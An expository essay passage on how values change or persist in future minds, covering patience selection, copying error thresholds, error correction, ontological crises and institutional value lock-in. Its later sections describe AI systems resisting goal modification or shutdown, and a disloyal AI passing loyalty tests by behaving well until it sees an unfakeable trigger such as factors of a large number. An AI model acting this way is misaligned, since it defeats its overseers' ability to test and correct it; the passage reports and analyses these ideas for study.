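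Christiano gives two reasons why history looks different. Animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that expanded were mostly those with an immediate urge to do so. Values also get lost between generations. Children's values differ from their parents', and a foundation that outlives its founder has to hire staff, so its values slowly drift back towards everyone else's. Minds that planned far ahead and could pass on their values intact would have neither problem.

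Christiano argues that selection would still favour patience. If patient investors start with a tenth of all wealth and their holdings grow by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else spends more and gets 2 per cent, the patient investors will own half of all wealth after about 225 years and 94 per cent after 500. He expects something similar in families, if people who care about the future have more children in order to influence it, and in politics, if they give up victories today to shape the government of the next century.

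The argument that patience favours altruism depends on people dying. Selfish people have no use for money they can't spend for 500 years, so the long-term savings belong to people who care what society will be like by then. Christiano thinks that what people want for the distant future is close to what they call morally good, partly because thinking about distant things brings out judgments that others would praise. Few people want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves, and even those who put their own nation first want some people to flourish. He guesses that a future built on humanity's combined long-term wishes might be ten times worse by his values than one built on his own wishes, but probably not a thousand times worse.

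He adds that altruists might produce most of the good in the world even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations. This is a judgment about what makes a future good, and someone who put less weight on population could accept his forecast but reject this judgment.

### How patient can evolved minds be?

Ordinary natural selection seems to set a limit on patience. *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994) calculates that if human impatience is in evolutionary balance, the long-term interest rate should be ln(2) per generation, or about 2 per cent a year. The number makes sense if a parent passes on half of its genes to each child. A benefit to the child, one generation later, is then worth half as much to the parent's genes as the same benefit to the parent. A discount rate *r* that halves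 the value of something in one generation satisfies

*e*⁻ʳ = ½, so *r* = ln(2) ≈ 0.69

A copy of an emulation starts with all of the original's values, not half, so this reason for discounting would disappear. That supports Christiano's view that accurate copying would strengthen selection for patience.

The risk of extinction would still be a reason for impatience. Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish the risk that an individual dies from the risk that humanity does. Having children can partly or fully make up for the first risk, depending on the assumptions, but nothing makes up for extinction. They find that extinction risk belongs in the discount rate even from the point of view of a "selfish gene". The size of the risk matters a great deal. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, something 500 years away counts for about one part in 22,000 of what it would count for today. If the only reason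 to discount were a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, it would count for about 61 per cent.

### Does patience lead to altruism?

Christiano's argument is weaker if people stop dying. A selfish person who expects to be alive in 500 years has a strong reason to save, so longer lives or brain emulation could let selfish people gain influence through patience too. Long-term goals also aren't always generous, as when the pharaohs built pyramids for their own afterlives.

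Forethought gives another reason to doubt that values will stay close together. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their values could move further apart as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be near each other after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. Future people may also redesign themselves or take advice from differently trained AI systems, which would make their values diverge more.

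Some of today's agreement on values also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure can evidently change what later generations sincerely believe, so values could diverge again if the pressure eased or came from a different source.

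An altruist also has to spend her savings eventually if her values are to shape anything. Her wealth will then grow more slowly than that of a rival who keeps saving. She can spend without losing influence if the competition has ended or nobody can take what she has, but otherwise her influence will shrink as she uses it.

Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects concern about suffering to be at a particular disadvantage in a race to settle space. People who want to create happy lives can expand first and create them later, but people who want to prevent suffering can't wait, because suffering caused along the way can't be undone. For example, if the fastest way to build new settlements used machines that could feel pain, people who minded would look for another method, while people who didn't could start at once.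 Buhler is very unsure how strong this effect would be. It would matter little if painless machines worked just as well.

Christiano makes a better case that patient values are likely to gain influence than that altruistic ones are. His argument shows that competition needn't make minds selfish, but patient minds could want many things, and some kinds of altruism are much easier to postpone than others.

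### Grace's four candidates

Of the four kinds of value that Grace asks about, long-term values look most likely to gain influence. They lead their holders to save and plan for successors, and they don't depend on having a body. The main dangers to their influence are extinction and loss of property, since wealth saved for 500 years has to survive any wars and taxes during that time.

Selfish values could gain or lose influence, depending on what a mind counts as itself. An emulation that cares about only one copy of itself may refuse to make short-lived copies and so lose work to emulations that make them. One that regards all its copies as itself has a selfish reason to make more, and those copies would spread its selfish values.

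"Far-mode" values require little sacrifice while their subject remains distant. Someone can want people in a hundred years to be generous without giving anything away today, so competition hardly affects that opinion. If patient people come to control most resources, such opinions could matter a great deal. But whoever eventually spends the money will be making a near-term decision, and may spend it on something else. Far-mode values are therefore more likely to shape the future if people commit themselves early, for example by putting money in a trust with strict rules.

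Biologically determined values have lasted well partly because nobody could change the genes behind them, so their record is poor evidence of how they will last once people can. They are probably the safest of the four kinds unless people edit those genes, in which case much depends on who does the editing. Some of these values also need hormones or hunger, which someone would have to simulate in a world of minds without bodies.

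### Danaher's map of possible values

The tests so far cover only values that people already hold. Danaher proposes to start with the whole range of value systems a future society might have. He calls this study axiological futurism, after axiology, the theory of what is good and bad.

In Danaher's scheme, a value system includes a list of goods and bads, a view about which beings matter, a ranking of both, and an attitude towards the goods, such as maximising or protecting them. A society can change the list, the range of beings that matter, or the ranking. The end of slavery can be described as widening that range or as changing the ranking. Growing acceptance of sex before marriage removed an item from the list of bads. Danaher thinks ideas and material conditions both drive such changes and usually affect each other.

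Danaher's method begins by laying out the logical possibilities, as the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini did for political freedom. Theories of freedom differ on whether a person is made less free only by actual interference or also by interference that someone could carry out but doesn't. They also differ on whether all interference counts or only unjustified interference. Combining these choices gives four conceptions of freedom. Mapping a whole value system this way would produce far more combinations, and Danaher suggests using computers to keep track of them.

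The next step is to find out what moves societies from one possibility to another, using history, experiments and comparisons between cultures. Japan, for example, uses and accepts robots more widely than most Western countries, so its attitudes may be an early sign of what others will think later. Danaher also recommends working in groups, because individual authors tend to focus on one technology and one favourite theory. In a project he took part in, members produced ideas, criticised them together, and then agreed on a set of research questions.

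Danaher adapts Morris's account of energy and values by replacing energy with intelligence, meaning the capacity to solve problems. He draws a triangle with a type of society at each corner and places real societies somewhere inside it. The first type relies on capable individuals and prizes freedom and personal responsibility. The second relies on coordinated groups and prizes solidarity and common ownership. In the third, machines do the important thinking, and people value leisure, games and abundance.

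The map's forecast for play differs from the table's. Play loses influence among minds that have to compete for a living, but gains it at Danaher's third corner, where machines do the work and people enjoy the proceeds. So the future of play may depend mostly on whether the people who like it still have to earn a living.

Danaher admits that the model is too simple and leaves out much of present-day politics, including disputes over identity. The model also assumes that a society run by machines would still serve people, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If they are right, people in such a society might have plenty of free time but little say over how long it would last.

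### Can anyone test these forecasts?

*Predicting what future people value*, the opening essay in Buhler's series, sets out a research agenda. Some of its questions are historical, such as why values changed in the past and which forecasting methods might predict further change. Others are about whether change will slow because of lock-in or moral agreement, or speed up because of AI, brain emulation or a global catastrophe. Buhler also asks what values a long period of moral reflection might produce, what aliens might value, and what a new civilisation on Earth might value if humans died out.

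Buhler takes up part of this agenda himself in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. "Grabby" values lead their holders to expand into new territory. He considers it almost trivially true that such values will be more common among the most powerful civilisations, but he is unsure how much more common, since minds with other goals might expand just as fast. He expects most of the selection to happen within each civilisation, unless its values are locked in early, which would leave only competition between civilisations. One reader thinks even selection within civilisations is fairly weak, because the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat grabbier than average. Buhler replies that a race for space hasn't begun.

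A reader of the opening essay argues that the field can't yet have made any successful predictions, because it seems to have existed only since 2021, and asks what it has achieved. Buhler answers that Danaher coined the name that year but the research is much older, and cites work by Hanson from 1998 and Bostrom from 2004 on how competition could eliminate compassion. He claims only that they raised important considerations, which can still lead to wrong forecasts, and in effect concedes that the field has no record of successful predictions.

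In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart predicted that western Europeans would come to put less weight on economic and physical security and more on self-expression, as people who had grown up in post-war prosperity replaced those who remembered scarcity. At the time, people who put security first outnumbered those who put self-expression first by about four to one. By around 2000 the two groups were roughly equal in size. But Inglehart could survey many of the people whose values he was predicting because they were already alive, which isn't possible for emulations or the children of edited parents.

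Researchers could build a longer record by publishing forecasts before each new wave of the World Values Survey. They could, for example, give a probability that Australians and Pakistanis will move further apart on how much they value obedience in children. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, a problem that both Danaher and Buhler mention. If people came to believe that patient investors would end up owning everything, they might vote to tax inheritances more heavily.

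Successfully predicting survey results would be little evidence that we can predict the values of minds that don't exist yet. Buhler wrote his essay to refute the view that our descendants' values will either resemble ours or be impossible to predict. In a later comment, he writes that he has become more sympathetic to a version of that view.

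## Could preventing mutation stop value change?

People could try to stop values from changing, rather than forecast how they will change. One way would be to prevent mutation, meaning unintended differences between an original and its copy. Living things can't prevent it entirely, because cells make occasional mistakes when they copy DNA, but computers come very close. If future minds run on computers that copy them perfectly, it may seem that their values will never drift.

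### How much error can copying stand?

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that selection can preserve a sequence of genetic letters only if copying is accurate enough. Suppose that a molecule copies itself *s* times as fast as its mutants, that it is *L* letters long, and that the copying process gets each letter wrong with probability *μ*. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is (1 − *μ*)ᴸ, and the original sequence persists only if

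*s* × (1 − *μ*)ᴸ > 1

Biologists call this limit the error threshold. For example, a molecule that copies itself twice as fast as its mutants has to make more than half of its copies accurately, or the mutants will outgrow it.

With that twofold advantage and an error rate of 1 per cent per letter, the longest sequence that can persist has 68 letters.

| Length in letters | Chance of a perfect copy | Original's share of the population in the long run |
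|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 81% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 48% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 21% |
| 68 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 69 | 49.98% | 0 |

Once the population has settled, the original must multiply exactly as fast as the average molecule. If the original's long-run share is *x*, the average speed is 1 + (*s* − 1)*x*, and the original produces perfect copies of itself at the rate *s*(1 − *μ*)ᴸ. Setting these equal gives *x* = (*s*(1 − *μ*)ᴸ − 1)/(*s* − 1). This ignores the rare mutants that mutate back to the original.

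A population can cross the threshold and still thrive. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains this with only two types. Suppose the first type has three offspring and the second has two. Mutation turns half of the first type's offspring into the second type, and kills a quarter of the second type's offspring. Each type then leaves 1.5 true copies of itself. If the mutation rate rises slightly, the first type disappears and the second takes over, because it loses a smaller share of its offspring to mutation. The population keeps growing throughout.

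Something similar could happen to values if minds copied themselves carelessly. A value that depended on thousands of details could disappear from a thriving population while cruder values survived. The comparison is loose, because many small changes to a brain probably don't affect what its owner cares about. Even in biology, whether a threshold exists, and where it lies, depends on how well the mutants survive and reproduce, as Wilke's *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005) points out. Most calculations assume that every mutant can reproduce, but many real mutants can't.

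The threshold also makes it hard to explain how life began. At an error rate of 1 per cent, selection can maintain a sequence of at most about 100 letters, which *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* equates to a protein of 33 amino acids. Encoding an enzyme that corrects copying errors would take a longer sequence. So, as Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains, error correction and long genomes each seem to have required the other to come first.

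Life somehow evolved past this problem. *Viruses in astrobiology* reports one copying error per 10,000 to one million letters in viruses that store their genes as RNA, and one per 10 billion to 100 billion letters in the group of organisms that includes plants and animals. *Viral quasispecies* (Domingo and Perales, 2019) reports that Qβ, the virus in Spiegelman's experiment, makes about one mistake per 10,000 letters. Its genome has a little over 4,000 letters, so about a third of its copies contain a mistake. Coronaviruses have much longer genomes and a proofreading enzyme that makes their copying about 15 times as accurate.

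Natural selection tends to favour accurate copying, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Selection probably can't make copying perfect, because each further improvement helps less than the one before, until chance matters more than the benefit.

### What if humans stopped mutating?

A human child has several dozen new mutations, because the genome is about three billion letters long and cells copy it many times between generations. If a treatment prevented all of these mutations, fewer children would have genetic diseases, but people would still differ at millions of places in their DNA.

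Each child would also still get a new combination of those differences. A parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, which allows more than eight million combinations, even without counting the pieces that paired chromosomes swap.

Selection could change a population a great deal using only these combinations. Suppose that diligence depends on 1,000 places in the genome, and that at each place half of all gene copies are a version that makes people slightly more diligent. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person has 1,000 of these versions, with a standard deviation of about 22. About one person in 250,000 would have 1,100 or more. Somebody with all 2,000 would be 45 standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. If diligent people had more children for long enough, the population would still move in that direction without new mutations.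 The lack of mutations would stop selection only when one version had taken over at every place, though real traits would run into other limits much sooner.

Preventing mutations would not affect non-genetic causes of value change. The share of Australians who named obedience as important in children fell by more than half in about four decades, which is far too fast for new mutations to explain.

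### How accurately can computers copy?

The simplest kind of digital error correction is to keep several copies of each bit and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Three copies give the wrong answer only if at least two of them are wrong, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

So a vote among three copies goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000. A vote among five goes wrong about once in 100,000, and a vote among seven about 3 times in 10 million. Each additional pair of copies makes a wrong answer about 30 times less likely.

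Other methods protect long messages with far fewer extra bits. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the noisy-channel theorem, which implies that a sender can make errors as rare as they like by adding a fixed proportion of extra bits, if the message is long enough. If a channel flips 1 per cent of bits at random, about 9 per cent more bits are enough, whereas keeping seven copies adds 600 per cent. The theorem doesn't specify how to design such a code, but the best modern codes come close to the limit, according to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on how long advanced AI could preserve a set of values.

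A mind also has to compute, and one early mistake in a long calculation can spoil everything after it. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The computer performs each step several times on different hardware and uses the most common result in the next step. Each extra copy reduces the chance of failure by a similar factor, so the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation that would take *w* operations on perfect hardware therefore takes roughly *w* log *w* on unreliable hardware. Going from a million operations to a trillion only about doubles the copies each step needs.

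Forethought links to a rough calculation of how long a computer could preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. Based on an error rate for ordinary computer memory, the calculation assumes each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. It also assumes the computer resets every bit to the majority value once a day.

| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
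|---|---|
| 1 | Any given bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | A million or two of the petabyte's bits are probably wrong |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

Keeping copies at different sites protects the data against earthquakes and careless staff. If each site has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its data on a given day, and someone replaces lost data within a day, then five sites have a 99.96 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without all failing at once. Five copies at each of five sites take up 25 times the original space. Somebody also has to supply electricity and replace worn-out machines for a billion years, which is much harder to guarantee than having enough copies.

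These figures assume that faults are independent. If all seven copies run the same software, and there is a one in 10,000 chance of a bug that corrupts them all, the vote goes wrong about once in 10,000 times. That is nearly 300 times as often as before, and using seventy copies wouldn't help. Keeping copies at separate sites protects the data against a meteor strike, but not against a bad update that reaches every site at once.

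Error correction also requires data made of distinct symbols, such as zeros and ones. A computer can restore a slightly weak "one" because it is still clearly a one. In an analogue recording, a slightly weak signal might be a fault or what the singer intended. Nearly all AI systems today are digital, and Forethought sees no sign of this changing soon.

### Would selection run out of material?

Accurate copying could leave natural selection without new variants to act on. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) makes this argument against Perry Metzger's prediction that selection would continue as long as resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replies that these conditions aren't enough. Selection depends on the covariance in Price's equation, so competitors must differ, their differences must affect how fast they multiply,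 and their descendants must inherit those differences over many rounds.

Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally split off new companies. But a new company often has little in common with its parent, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations, and most of a company's complicated features exist because people designed them. DNA, in contrast, is copied accurately enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations, after which another gene can build on it.

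Yudkowsky's other example is a hypothetical nanodevice, a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. Engineers could encrypt its building instructions so that one wrong bit would scramble the whole text. An error in a gene often changes it only slightly, but an error in these instructions would make them useless, leaving selection nothing to favour. If a device built its offspring with a crooked arm, it would still pass on correct instructions, so the crooked arm would disappear in the next generation.

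A few faults might reproduce themselves anyway. Yudkowsky imagines a robot arm that lacks one carbon atom and therefore builds other arms without that atom. Suppose the missing atom lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The ratio of faulty to normal devices would take about 100 million rounds of copying to double. But after fewer than 300 rounds, a single device would have more descendants than there are atoms in the visible universe. The devices would run out of material long before selection made any difference, unless old ones kept dying and making room for new ones.

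This is a strong argument that perfectly copied machines won't evolve complicated new features, which is all that Yudkowsky claims. It is a weaker argument that their values are safe, because a population can lose a value without evolving anything complicated. One reader of the essay gives the example of nanodevices with a circuit that makes them stop copying at some point. A single fault in that circuit could start a population that never stopped. Encrypted instructions might prevent that fault, but they wouldn't help with the reader's other example, a rare kind of space coloniser that exists from the start and comes to dominate the frontier because it expands fastest.

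### What perfect copying leaves in Price's equation

The transmission term of Price's equation covers every difference between a mind and its copies. Perfect copying removes the differences caused by copying mistakes, but not those caused by edits or by what the copies learn before they make copies of their own. A mind's goals can change in response to new information even if the computer running it processes that information without error.

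Perfect copying also does not affect the selection term (the covariance), which depends on differences that already exist. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) mentions Price's view that selection can act even on collections of inanimate objects, which don't reproduce. If a company runs 1,000 different minds and switches off the 200 that most want time off, the average desire for time off falls even though nothing was copied.

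The equation doesn't include changes in circumstances. A mind can value friendship exactly as much as before and still see its friends less, because it now has to work longer to pay for its hardware.

Accurate copying can even help selection eliminate a value. In the earlier example, a few converts in each round were enough to keep the share of resting minds at 50 per cent. If those converts came from copying mistakes instead of persuasion, correcting the mistakes would let the share fall towards zero. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) notes that selection can't keep its results stable when the transmission term is much larger than the covariance. Error correction removes one possible cause of a large transmission term.

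### Three populations of perfect copies

Suppose every mind in an economy is a perfect copy of one emulated nurse. The copies all have the same values, so the covariance is zero, and there are no copying errors. Their values stay the same until the copies learn different things or somebody edits them.

Preventing mutation would also preserve the nurse's faults. If she was a little too deferential to doctors, a billion copies of her would be too. A sales pitch that persuades one copy will probably persuade any other copy that hears it in the same state. Running the same decision on seven copies would catch a hardware fault but not a mistake in her judgment, because all seven would make the same mistake. Her values could also lose influence without changing, if her copies shared the world with other minds that multiplied faster.

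An economy with many kinds of mind is less stable, even if the minds copy themselves perfectly. Suppose 90 per cent of minds put family first, 9.9 per cent put work first but keep some hobbies, and 0.1 per cent care only about work. Each round, the minds with hobbies copy themselves 1 per cent more than the family-minded ones, and those that care only about work copy themselves 2 per cent more.

| Rounds | Family first | Work first, with hobbies | Only work |
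|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| 400 | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 21% | 78.5% |
| 800 | 0.01% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

If a round takes a week, the process ends in about 15 years. The share of hard workers with hobbies rises for the first eight years, then falls almost as quickly. During the rise, an observer might reasonably conclude that this group would come to dominate.

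Once nearly everyone belongs to the fastest-copying kind, little variation is left and selection stops. Error correction then preserves that kind's values as faithfully as it would have preserved any other's. Without mutation, no faster-copying kind can arise, so the kind that takes over must have existed at the start. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the initial mix, and a kind that starts as a thousandth of the population can end up as nearly all of it.

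A population of identical minds can turn into this kind of contest if editing is allowed. Suppose one employer among a million edits its copy of the nurse so that she no longer misses her family, and this lets her copy herself 1 per cent faster. Computers copy the edit as accurately as everything else, so her descendants inherit it. They equal the originals in number after about 1,400 rounds, or 27 years if a round takes a week. If the edit makes her copy herself 10 per cent faster, they catch up in less than three years.

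Edits can also be much larger than mutations. Yudkowsky observes that people who redesign a company make complicated changes all at once, which random mutation could hardly ever do. An engineer who edits a mind could do the same, for example by removing the desire for companionship and adding a skill that makes solitude advantageous. Even if perfect copying eliminated mutations, such edits could still produce new kinds of mind.

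An edit can also spread without competition. If the owner of all the copies sends out an update that halves the weight each copy gives to leisure, the average weight halves in one round. In the Price equation, the covariance term is then zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change.

Digital signatures could prevent some of this. Software companies already use them to make phones reject programs that someone else has altered, and a computer could similarly reject a mind with unauthorised edits. The copies' values would then depend on whoever held the signing key and whether anyone could build a computer that skipped the check.

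### What if rivals keep adapting?

A mind that refuses every edit may also lose to minds that accept useful ones. RNA viruses provide some evidence that copying more accurately can be a disadvantage. Vignuzzi and colleagues (2006) studied a strain of poliovirus that copies itself more accurately than usual and found that it was worse at reaching the brains of infected mice. They suggested that the virus needs a variety of mutants to spread through the body. Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2018) found that the same strain adapted to new conditions about as well as the ordinary virus but copied itself more slowly, so its slowness, rather than a lack of mutants, could explain its weakness.

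Error correction should take far fewer resources for digital minds. Storing 25 copies of everything would be a serious burden, but a mind could store that many copies of only the few files its values depend on. Its rivals would also want to avoid random faults, which are far more likely to break a mind than to improve it.

Turning down improvements is a more serious disadvantage, because it can grow. Suppose that 99 per cent of minds refuse all edits and the other 1 per cent, the adaptable minds, accept helpful ones. Both kinds copy themselves equally fast at first, but new edits add 0.01 percentage points to the adaptable minds' advantage each round. After 100 rounds the adaptable minds are still less than 2 per cent of the population. They become the majority after about 305 rounds and exceed 99.9 per cent by round 500.

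This wouldn't happen if minds could update their skills without changing their values. A nurse who learns a new surgical technique doesn't have to stop loving her daughter. Forethought suggests that values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if, among other things, AI systems were equally good at gaining resources and solving problems whatever their final goals. The minds in the example would then refuse only edits to their values, and would lose nothing by doing so. But some edits are useful because they change values, such as the one that stopped the nurse from missing her family.

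Competition would also matter less if there were nothing left to adapt to. Forethought argues that once people have invented all the major technologies, new ones can't keep favouring new values. That could take a long time, and minds that refused to adapt might not survive until then.

The report's main answer is dominance. If an institution already has far more economic and military power than everyone else, a new technology is unlikely to give a small rival enough advantage to overtake it. The institution wouldn't need the most capable minds, because it could forbid others to build them. In the example, the minds that refused edits could have banned editing at any time in the first hundred rounds, when they made up over 98 per cent of the population. By round 400 they would have been far too weak to do so. Dominance therefore works only for a group that gains it early and uses it before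 falling behind, and it protects whatever values that group has.

Forethought makes an exception for alien civilisations, which might already be stronger when the institution first met them. A ban on new technology could also leave the institution unable to cope with changes in nature. Plants and animals will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun gets hotter. A society that had stopped developing technology before it could leave Earth might then have no way to save its values, even if it had kept a perfect copy of them.

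## Can values be held steady in minds that keep learning, and at what cost?

Error correction can keep a stored mind exactly as it was, but a mind that does any work has to learn. Suppose a hospital runs the emulated nurse for ten years on computers that never make a mistake. She starts out believing that doctors should do everything they can to keep a patient alive. After sitting with several thousand dying people, she cares more about patients' comfort and less about how long they live. A second copy that had lived through the same ten years would match her bit for bit, so comparing the two would reveal no fault.

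According to Forethought's report on lock-in, the seriousness of this problem may depend on how a mind stores its goals. An AI system might keep its goals in a separate file that learning doesn't change, so it could learn any number of facts without acquiring new goals. Human values seem instead to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change with experience.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a file could hold values like ours. Organisms tell good from bad with many mechanisms that evolved at different times, respond to different situations, and mostly work implicitly. The paper concludes that nobody can reduce values to a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Designers could save a whole mind instead, but it would have to think about a new case before judging it, and would then be learning again.

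AI systems might still hold their values more steadily than people do. Forethought notes that people's values change when they go hungry, grow old, face social pressure or hear a new argument, probably because such changes were useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training shapes a system's goals could leave out many of these causes, but not new information, since a system that never learned would be useless for most jobs.

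### When a goal no longer fits the world

A mind may discover that the things it cares about aren't what it thought they were. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for this. An ontology here is a mind's model of what exists. De Blanc imagines a system whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The system then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly separate objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, so the system has to work out what its goal now means.

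He works through a much simpler case. A robot believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's solution is to match each new cell with the old ones. If *φ*ᵢⱼ is the probability that new cell *j* corresponds to old cell *i*, and *U*(*i*) is the value the robot gave to old cell *i*, then

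value of new cell *j* = Σᵢ *φ*ᵢⱼ *U*(*i*)

Under a good match, the two models make similar predictions. If the robot translates its position into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should end up roughly where the same step would take it in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc's program started from random matches and adjusted them to reduce the total error. He ran it ten times and kept the best result, shown rounded in the second column of the table.

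| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the robot wanted old cell 4 | Value if it wanted old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that wanted the right-hand end goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. A robot that wanted the third cell may go to the wrong place. In the old corridor, that cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left. These are now different cells, and the match sends the robot to the one near the right end. If it had wanted to be two steps from the left, it will stand in the wrong cell from now on. Its original goal could not have settled which cell was right, because the two descriptions had always picked out the same one.

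De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining a system's goal in terms of its inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. He rejects this because people care about what happens in the world, and a system that cared only about the signal might tamper with it.

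People go through ontological crises too. Someone who wants to honour her ancestors' spirits may stop believing in spirits. She might still tend the graves, try to live as her grandparents would have wished, or give up honouring her ancestors altogether. The philosophers who disagreed about whether a person survives a machine that destroys and rebuilds the body had a similar problem. Staying alive and keeping the same body have always gone together, so few people have had to decide which they want.

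### Why a mind might guard its goals

A mind that could foresee such changes might try to prevent them. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates why with a chess-playing robot whose owner wants to make it care about draughts as well. The robot judges the proposal by its only goal, which is to win at chess. It would play less chess if it also liked draughts, so it resists the change, even without any special attachment to its own character.

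Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "goal-content integrity" for an agent's motive to preserve its final goals, but not its instrumental ones. He thinks this motive is in a sense more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as the others keep the same final goals.

The argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. A mind with a slightly mistaken version of human values would have the same reason to resist correction as one with the right version. Wanting to keep a goal also doesn't guarantee keeping it. The AI trading agents that drifted from their assigned goals in experiments weren't trying to change.

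A mind can protect a goal more easily if it knows exactly what the goal is. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) predicts that systems whose designers left their goals implicit in a complicated program will try to state them clearly, so that later versions don't change them by accident. But stating the goals could itself cause drift if *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right that values are hard to write down. A mind that turned its love of its friends into a formula, for example, would protect the formula and lose whatever the formula left out.

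A mind can sometimes serve its present goal better by changing it. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps its goal and is left running, and 500 if it adds draughts to its goal. If its owner will unplug it with probability *p* for refusing to change, it expects 1,000 × (1 − *p*) wins from refusing, so it should agree whenever *p* is more than a half. In Omohundro's examples of such bargains, a very poor system might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products, and a defeated army of machines might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

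Other exceptions arise when outsiders can inspect a mind. It might adopt a real desire for revenge to deter attacks, or a real desire to keep its promises so that partners will trust it. Omohundro credits the idea about revenge to Shulman. Bostrom adds that a mind may discard part of a goal if storing it takes more resources than it is worth, and that some minds want to have different goals, like a selfish person who wishes he were compassionate. People who decide to have a child often expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children at the time.

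Omohundro treats most of these as odd cases, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) think competition could make them normal. If minds can partly observe each other's goals, then having the right goals helps a mind bargain, make threats and resist blackmail. Miller and colleagues suggest that AI systems in highly competitive environments might all end up with nearly the same goals, the ones that best influence other minds. This wouldn't count as drift, because each system would have chosen its changes deliberately, but their original values would still have lost their influence. The argument that minds protect their goals is therefore strongest for a mind with no serious rivals.

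### How an institution could keep its values

Forethought asks how an institution could keep its values even if the minds working for it sometimes changed their own values. In its report, Forethought assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It also expects that developers could learn to give such systems the goals they intend, given enough time and effort.

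The founders of a world government might want it to preserve democracy forever. Five hundred years later, people might be able to copy themselves, and officials would have to decide whether every copy gets a vote. If so, anyone who could afford a million copies could win an election.

The officials could wake a fresh copy of a mind the founders had saved and ask it to judge. This judge has had no chance to drift, but it has never heard of people copying themselves, and whoever explains the situation could sway its verdict. So the officials wake many judges and give each one a different account, with the arguments in a different order. Some judges advise on how to brief the others, and then they all discuss the case. A majority vote can remove differences due to chance, but not a bias that all the judges share.

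Most work can't wait for a court. An engineer who spends years designing a new kind of power station has to learn a great deal, and any of it might change her values. Copies of her that have learned less could check each design before anyone builds it. They wouldn't understand every detail, but they could block anything catastrophic. Workers whose jobs require little memory could return to a tested state at the end of each day.

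Forethought tentatively suggests that an institution with complicated values should leave their interpretation to a central court. Supervisors would then only need to check that a worker was trying to do what the court would want. A worker who met an unfamiliar case would ask for guidance, and distant branches would be less likely to develop their own versions of democracy and fight over them. But a corrupted court would corrupt everything below it, which is one reason to have several courts. Distance is another problem, since a message to a settlement 100 light years away takes a century to arrive.

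The institution would also have to test its workers' loyalty, for example by putting copies of them in simulated emergencies. A disloyal system could pass these tests by behaving perfectly until it saw a signal that no tester could fake. The signal could be the two prime factors of a certain huge number, which the system could easily check by multiplying them, but which testers might find practically impossible to work out. Supervisors would have to watch the system closely whenever it met something they couldn't have simulated, or read its intentions from its internal workings. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution willing to spend enough could develop AI it could read that well.

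If the systems can suffer, these methods could be appalling. Officials would wake minds to ask a single question, stage emergencies to frighten them, and erase whatever they had learned. Forethought acknowledges that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and says that AI systems might matter morally too. It describes the methods partly because unscrupulous people could use them.

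### Has a mind drifted or learned something?

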